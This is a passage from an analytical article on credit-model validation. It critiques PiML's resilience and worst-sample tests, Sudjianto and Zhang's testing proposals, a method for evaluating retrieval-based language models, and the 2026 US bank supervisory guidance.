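Once PiML has selected the cases, it compares their features with those of the remaining test cases. The default measure is the population stability index. According to PiML's *Data Quality (Drift Test)*, the software divides a feature into ten bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two samples in bin i. Identical distributions give zero. Suppose a feature has only two values, "late" and "on time", and 45% of the selected clients are late compared with 13% of the others. The PSI is

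0.32 × ln(0.45/0.13) + (−0.32) × ln(0.55/0.87) ≈ 0.54

Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI of 0.1 indicates a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one.

The PSI formula gives an infinite value if a bin is empty in one of the samples. Prakash R and colleagues got this result for one month's repayment status when they compared the most volatile 10% of clients with the rest, because 0.02% of the other clients had a status that none of the volatile clients had.

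PiML's developers applied the resilience test to XGB2 on the Taiwan credit data. For the 30% of cases with the largest residuals, PSI was highest for PAY_1, the most recent repayment status, at about 0.55. The worst of ten clusters also differed most on PAY_1, using a different distance measure. The weak region in the earlier WeakSpot test was also in PAY_1.

The developers then selected the worst cases separately within each level of PAY_1. This kept the feature's distribution nearly fixed, so its PSI necessarily fell sharply. The step is useful for seeing which other features still differ.

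### The hard-sample result for Taiwan

When the hard sample was less than 40% of the test data, XGB2's accuracy was around 0.5, which PiML compares to that of a random classifier. This is far below the model's overall accuracy of about 83%, and simple arithmetic gives reason to doubt it.

The model is wrong for about 17% of clients. If it is right for only half of the hardest 30%, the errors in that group affect 15% of all clients and make up nearly nine-tenths of the model's errors. Its accuracy for the other 70% would be about 97%. A group of the same size that included every error would have an accuracy of 43%, so the hard sample is close to the worst possible selection.

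The features alone are unlikely to identify the errors that well. A likelier explanation is that XGB-B ranks the same test cases it learned from and can partly memorize which ones were marked. A validator could check this by training XGB-B on half of the test cases and using it to rank the other half.

### A perfect model fails the worst-sample test

The worst-sample method has a deeper problem, because it selects cases by their outcomes. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a 10% risk of default, and a model correctly predicts 10% for each. About 100 default. Their residuals are 0.9 and the others' are −0.1, so the worst tenth consists of the defaulters. The Brier score is 0.09 overall and 0.81 in the worst tenth, so the test shows a sharp drop in performance even though no better model exists for these borrowers.

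If accuracy is the score, the test adds no information beyond the overall accuracy. With a cutoff of 0.5, every wrong prediction has a larger residual than every right one, so the wrong ones rank worst. A model with an error rate of 17% will have an accuracy of zero in the worst 10% of cases and 43% in the worst 30%, whatever kinds of borrower it gets wrong.

The PSI comparison can show whether the errors follow a pattern. In the example, defaulters differ from other borrowers only by chance, so PSI should be near zero for every feature in a large sample. A high PSI shows that the errors are concentrated among recognizable borrowers, but not that the model is at fault. If half of the 1,000 borrowers have a 2% risk of default and half have a 40% risk, a perfect model's worst 100 cases will include about 90 from the riskier half, and the PSI for risk group will be about 1.06. The PSI of 0.55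 for PAY_1 could likewise mean only that clients who pay late are harder to predict.

Selecting test cases by their features keeps a model from being rewarded or penalized for luck. An outer sample of the 1,000 borrowers with equal risk would contain about 10% defaulters, and the perfect model would pass. The worst cluster would look only slightly bad, because PiML picks the group where the model happened to do worst. But unusual cases can be easy to predict, such as a client with a huge credit limit and a spotless record. XGB2's score on the Taiwan outer sample rose and fell as the sample grew, with no clear trend.

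Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) offer a more careful version of the same idea in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The validator chooses the features that may define a group and the smallest group size that matters, such as 5% of the population. A second model estimates the expected error for each combination of those features, which averages out chance variation. The method then finds the group of that size with the highest expected error. For the borrowers with equal risk, the expected error is the same for everyone, so the worst group has the same expected error as the whole population. Selecting on inputs and outcomes together, as PiML's worst sample does, is the most conservative choice in their framework. Unlike PiML's hard-sample method, their basic procedure estimates the expected errors on one part of the data and measures the worst group on another.

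Even then, as with WeakSpot, a low score may be the best any model could achieve. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) compared training methods across patient groups and found that none of the alternatives consistently improved the worst group's results over ordinary training on all the data.

### Why none of the four is a recession

All four methods select from cases whose outcomes the bank already knows. Choosing by features changes the mix of borrowers but not how a given kind of borrower behaves. Suppose 80% of a bank's borrowers have steady incomes and a 2% default rate, while 20% have unstable incomes and a 10% rate, so 3.6% default overall. If the mix shifts to half and half, the overall rate rises to 6%, but a model that predicts 2% and 10% is still right about both groups. In a recession, the rates themselves might double. The mix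 would be unchanged and PSI on the features would be zero, but overall defaults would reach 7.2% and the model would predict half the true risk for every borrower.

The worst-sample method selects borrowers by outcome, so it can raise the default rate among those with a low predicted risk. However, it also selects borrowers with a high predicted risk who repaid, and a recession would make such borrowers rarer.

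Prakash R and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them, and they do not expect any model to withstand every kind of shift. A bank that kept its loan records from 2008 and 2009 can at least test a new model on them. The Taiwan data covers six months of 2005, so no subset of it can show how the same clients would have repaid in a worse economy.

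## The argument that performance is not enough, 2024 to 2026

After retiring from Wells Fargo, Sudjianto gave talks titled "Performance Is Not All You Need" at UNC Charlotte and Loyola University Chicago in 2024. He had worked through several crises by then, and he told GDS Link's podcast that a model works in good times, when a bank can do without it, and stops working in bad times, when the bank needs it to predict losses.

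Most of his argument is in the abstract, Loyola University Chicago's *Performance Is Not All You Need*, and in a seminar summary, UNC Charlotte's *Developing Trustworthy AI*. The podcast adds the point about lending. Put in order, the case is:

1. Machine learning models make mistakes even when their code has no bugs.
2. A performance score does not show under what conditions the mistakes occur.
3. In high-risk uses, mistakes are costly and hard to undo. A bank that approves a loan may still hold it in the next recession.
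4. Banks have more than a decade of practice in finding such failures before a model goes into use.
5. Therefore, anyone who uses machine learning for high-risk decisions should do as banks do, and check a model's conceptual soundness and weaknesses as well as its score.

Sudjianto supports the first premise by contrasting deterministic code with models that are "inherently probabilistic". But most credit models are deterministic too, since the same application always gets the same score. They differ from ordinary code because a programmer can usually specify the right output in advance, whereas nobody knows in advance which applicants will repay.

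The fourth premise is the weakest. American banks had worked under SR 11-7 for nine years when the pandemic began, and by Sudjianto's account their models' data contained nothing like the jump in unemployment. That history doesn't show that validation produces models that keep working in a crisis. Sudjianto draws the more modest lesson that a bank should work out beforehand what can go wrong and prepare a playbook, so that it can respond at once.

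He calls this kind of validation "model hacking". The validator attacks her own bank's model, looking for conditions that make it fail. In ordinary scoring, failures appear only as often as they occur in the data. In the earlier example of 10,000 borrowers, a random sample of 100 would include about five of the 500 in the weak segment, while a validator searching for failures would examine all 500.

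### Root causes, business harm and acceptable risk

In October 2024, Sudjianto and Zhang described how a bank should test its models beyond accuracy. In their approach, validators look for the root causes of model failures and estimate what each failure would cost the business. The bank then prevents or limits the failures that exceed its threshold of acceptable risk.

To find the cause, the validator starts with a segment where the model does badly and identifies which features contribute most to the errors and in which ranges, for instance credit scores below 500 or above 800. She then compares errors on training and test data. If both are high, the model may be too simple, and developers can add an interaction between features such as income and employment history. If only the test errors are high, the model has probably overfitted and needs a penalty on complexity. The first diagnosis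 is less certain, because both errors are also high when nothing in the data can predict the outcome.

Measuring harm in money can change which segments matter. Suppose a repaid loan earns a bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000. In each of two segments, the model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 applicants, so the segments look equally weak when sliced by accuracy. In the first, the errors are all good borrowers whom the bank turned down, and it misses out on $200,000 in profit. In the second, they are all approved borrowers who defaulted, and the bank loses $1.8 million.

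By the same arithmetic, a bank willing to lose $450,000 per 1,000 applicants could set its error threshold at 45% in the first segment and 5% in the second. At 45%, it would wrongly refuse 450 of every 1,000 applicants, which would be hard to defend to them. Sudjianto told GDS Link that a loan decision can shape a person's economic future, but a threshold based on cost to the business leaves out that harm. Fairness tests, which he notes are legally required for lending, address part of this harm by showing whether a model treats one group worse than another. But a model that wrongly refuses 45% of every group could pass them.

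### What the paper adds to the four checks

For reliability, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest acting on uncertainty, for example by approving fewer loans where a bank is less sure of its predictions. This protects the bank but can prolong the uncertainty. If the predictions are uncertain because the bank has lent to few people of a certain kind, refusing more of them keeps it from collecting the data that would improve its predictions.

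On robustness, Sudjianto and Zhang warn against "benign overfitting", in which a model fits noise in its training data but still looks accurate on historical data. Statisticians usually use the term for a model that fits the noise yet predicts new cases well. Sudjianto and Zhang worry that the harm appears later, as in the California house-price models whose overfitting showed up only after researchers added noise. They also propose an invariance test, in which the validator changes something irrelevant, such as the formatting of an application, and checks that the output stays the same. This avoids a problem with PiML's noise test, in which changing an input might really change the risk.

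Sudjianto and Zhang's most useful addition is to resilience testing. They propose using matching to detect concept drift, in which borrowers with the same features start to behave differently. PiML's four ways of selecting a harder population can't detect this change. For each new borrower, the validator finds the most similar borrowers in the validation or test data, then compares the residuals of the two groups. If the residuals are alike, any drop in performance comes from a changed mix of borrowers, but if they differ, the relationship between features and outcomes has changed.

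The lender's model correctly predicts a 2% default rate for applicants with steady incomes and 10% for those with unstable incomes. If more applicants have unstable incomes, the average residual stays at zero for both the new borrowers and their matches. If instead a recession doubles both default rates and the mix stays at 80% steady and 20% unstable, the new borrowers' average residual rises to 0.036, while the matches' average stays at zero.

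The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of those they recommend, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. That gap would also be 0.036 here, and each group would need about 2,850 borrowers for it to be significant at the 5% level. A comparison of the average residuals would need only about 300. Both tests require knowing who defaulted, so the bank can't run them before it makes the loans.

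In the paper, Sudjianto and Zhang also mistakenly treat the Jensen-Shannon divergence as another name for PSI, which could mislead a bank about drift. The divergence compares each sample with the average of the two and lies between 0 and 1, whereas PSI has no upper limit. In the earlier example, where 45% of one group and 13% of the other paid late, PSI is 0.54, which the usual rule of thumb counts as severe. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.09, so a bank that applied the usual PSI limit of 0.1 to it would see no problem.

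### From PiML to MoDeVa

On 30 March 2025, Sudjianto announced a successor to PiML under the heading "Farewell PiML, Hello MoDeVa!" on the project's page, SelfExplainML's *PiML-Toolbox*. MoDeVa stands for model development and validation. Near the top of the announcement, he listed new types of interpretable model, including mixtures of experts, which send each case to one of several smaller models. He and Zhang had recommended mixtures of experts for resilience in the 2024 paper, because a bank can retrain the smaller model that handles one group of borrowers without changing the rest.

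The tests cover mostly the same areas as before. The package page, PyPI's *MoDeVa*, lists explanation, diagnostics, robustness, fairness and model comparison. Its example slices the bike data by hour and compares two models in each slice. It uses quantile bins, which hold roughly equal numbers of cases and so avoid the nearly empty bins that PiML's default equal-width bins can produce. Solytics Partners' *MoDeVa*, a marketing page for the software, also lists causality-based feature selection as part of the conceptual soundness module.

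From PiML to MoDeVa, the license changed more than the tests did. PiML is open source under the Apache 2.0 license, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PiML-Toolbox*. MoDeVa is proprietary, with a free tier for developers and enterprise tiers that unlock all its functions.

### Testing language models

Sudjianto told GDS Link in 2024 that generative AI was powerful but "very unreliable". That November, *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described a method for testing systems that write answers based on passages they look up in a fixed set of documents. A bank might use such a system to answer customers' questions about fees. PiML's tests compare a prediction with an actual outcome, but a question about fees can have many good answers, so there is no single outcome from which to calculate a residual.

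The method has four main steps:

1. Software sorts the documents into topics and samples passages from each. A language model writes questions about them, some simple and some that require several passages.
2. Software scores the answers. To measure groundedness, meaning how well the retrieved passages support an answer, it converts every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each sentence in the answer, it finds the most similar sentence in the passages, then averages the similarities.
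3. People grade a sample of the answers, and a statistical model converts the software's scores into the probability that a person would approve.
4. Conformal prediction, applied to a second graded sample, gives each new answer a set of plausible grades. If the set includes both "good" and "bad", a person should review the answer.

The groundedness score is another average that can hide a failure. An answer whose three sentences have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 scores 0.70, although the third sentence may be an invented fee. The researchers therefore also pick out the least supported sentence. Similarity can also miss contradictions, since "the fee is refundable" closely resembles "the fee is not refundable". To catch these, they propose a second kind of model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

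One of their measures of completeness does not work as intended. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, in this case the content of the passages into the content of the answer. The researchers simplify it by averaging the distances between every sentence in the passages and every sentence in the answer. Suppose the passages consist of two unrelated sentences at a distance of 1 from each other. The average distance is 0.5 whether the answer repeats both sentences or only one. The true Wasserstein distance is 0 for the complete answer and 0.5 for the incomplete one.

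Sudjianto and colleagues prefer these measures to having one language model grade another, because the grader may share the other model's misconceptions and nobody can see how it arrived at its grade. Their alternative is only partly transparent, because a validator can see which two sentences the software matched, but a neural network produces the numbers that represent the sentences and a language model still writes the questions.

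The four checks carry over unevenly:

| Check | Model that predicts defaults | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Segments defined by one or two features | Performance broken down by one or two characteristics |
| Reliability | Interval around the prediction | Set of plausible human grades |
| Robustness | Small noise in the inputs | Varied, hostile and unfamiliar inputs |
| Resilience | A changed mix of cases | No separate test; unfamiliar inputs come under robustness |

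Reliability testing changes the most when it is applied to language models. The interval around a predicted house price shows how far off the prediction may be, whereas the set of grades for a language model shows the uncertainty in the software's prediction of what a human grader would decide. If the graders miss a wrong fee, software trained on their grades will miss it too.

### The guidance of April 2026

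The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect a bank to judge the results of its outcomes analysis against the model's objectives and business use. If the bank finds material errors, or persistent deviations outside its own performance thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies mention back-testing and outlier analysis as possible methods and say the choice depends on the model and the data.

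Much of this fits Sudjianto and Zhang's procedure, but the agencies put little pressure on banks to follow it. Their section on testing covers new cases, later periods and alternative assumptions, but does not repeat the 2011 instruction to try extreme inputs. They set no enforceable standards and will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Each bank chooses its own tests and the thresholds for passing them, which makes the agencies' warning about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators more important.

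They excluded generative AI and AI agents that act on their own as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank is supposed to use its own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The same day, the OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use AI.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted following an executive order. The framework is intended mainly for generative AI and agents, and testing is one of its sixteen components. It suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, so a simple agent with permission to move money can rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues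 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. It therefore does not require a bank to run Sudjianto's tests on a language model.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

A bank may have to choose between a model that is more accurate on clean data and one that copes better with noise. The California errors that Cui and colleagues measured for the medium and large ridge penalties, on clean data and with 5% noise, show how to turn this into a calculation. If a share q of cases has noisy inputs and the rest are clean, the large penalty is better only when

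0.170(1 − q) + 0.287q < 0.155(1 − q) + 0.295q

This holds when q is above about 65%. By the same method, the medium penalty does better than having no penalty once about 3% of cases are noisy. So a bank with occasional recording errors should choose the medium penalty, even though the large one does best in the noise test.

For loan approvals, Sudjianto puts resilience first. He told GDS Link that continuous learning makes sense for recommending videos, where a company might retrain its model every 15 minutes, but is "bonkers" for approving loans, because the bank can't take back a loan when conditions change. He added that a lender who has to change its model has a very bad one. This goes too far, because the bank can still use a better model for the next applicant. His paper with Zhang recommends regular recalibration and even continuous learning to keep models resilient, though it warns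 that models that learn continuously can overfit to short-term noise.

### What a passed test is worth

A long list of passed tests can make a bank overconfident. Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and the tests catch 60% of the flawed models while wrongly failing 20% of the sound ones. Among models that pass, the share with a flaw is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 5%

Passing the tests cuts the risk roughly in half. But if the flaw will only appear in a kind of recession that the bank has no records of, the tests will fail flawed and sound models equally often, and the risk will still be 10% after a pass.

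Sudjianto responds by assuming that every model will be wrong. Where outcomes are highly uncertain, as in forecasting losses under economic stress, he recommends running a rival model alongside the main one, since different models fail in different ways. Large disagreements between the two would be a sign that the bank faces unfamiliar conditions. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because both may have learned from the same years of data. The agencies also acknowledge in SR 26-2 that material risk can remain after rigorous validation.

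Shared software adds to the problem. Sudjianto says both developers and validators at Wells Fargo used PiML widely. He and Zhang want developers to start validating early, with independent reviewers checking their work. Early testing can catch mistakes when they are easier to fix, but developers who know the tests can also adjust a model until it passes. If validators then run the same tests on the same data, they learn little new. They could hold back data that the developers have never seen, or look for weaknesses the standard tests don't cover.

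### Sudjianto's commercial interest

Sudjianto has a professional stake in the demand for testing. His employer, H2O.ai, hired him to develop testing products and published his paper with Zhang as a booklet in December 2024. He also promotes his own tools in the GDS Link interview, where he says banks no longer have an excuse for using opaque models on tabular data because PiML offers interpretable ones.

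This is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Bank supervisors were already asking for many of these tests in 2011, and he released PiML for free. On the podcast, he cited more than 300,000 downloads to show how widely people use it. A bank deciding whether to pay for MoDeVa would need another kind of evidence, such as whether models that did badly on the tests went on to lose more money than models that did well.
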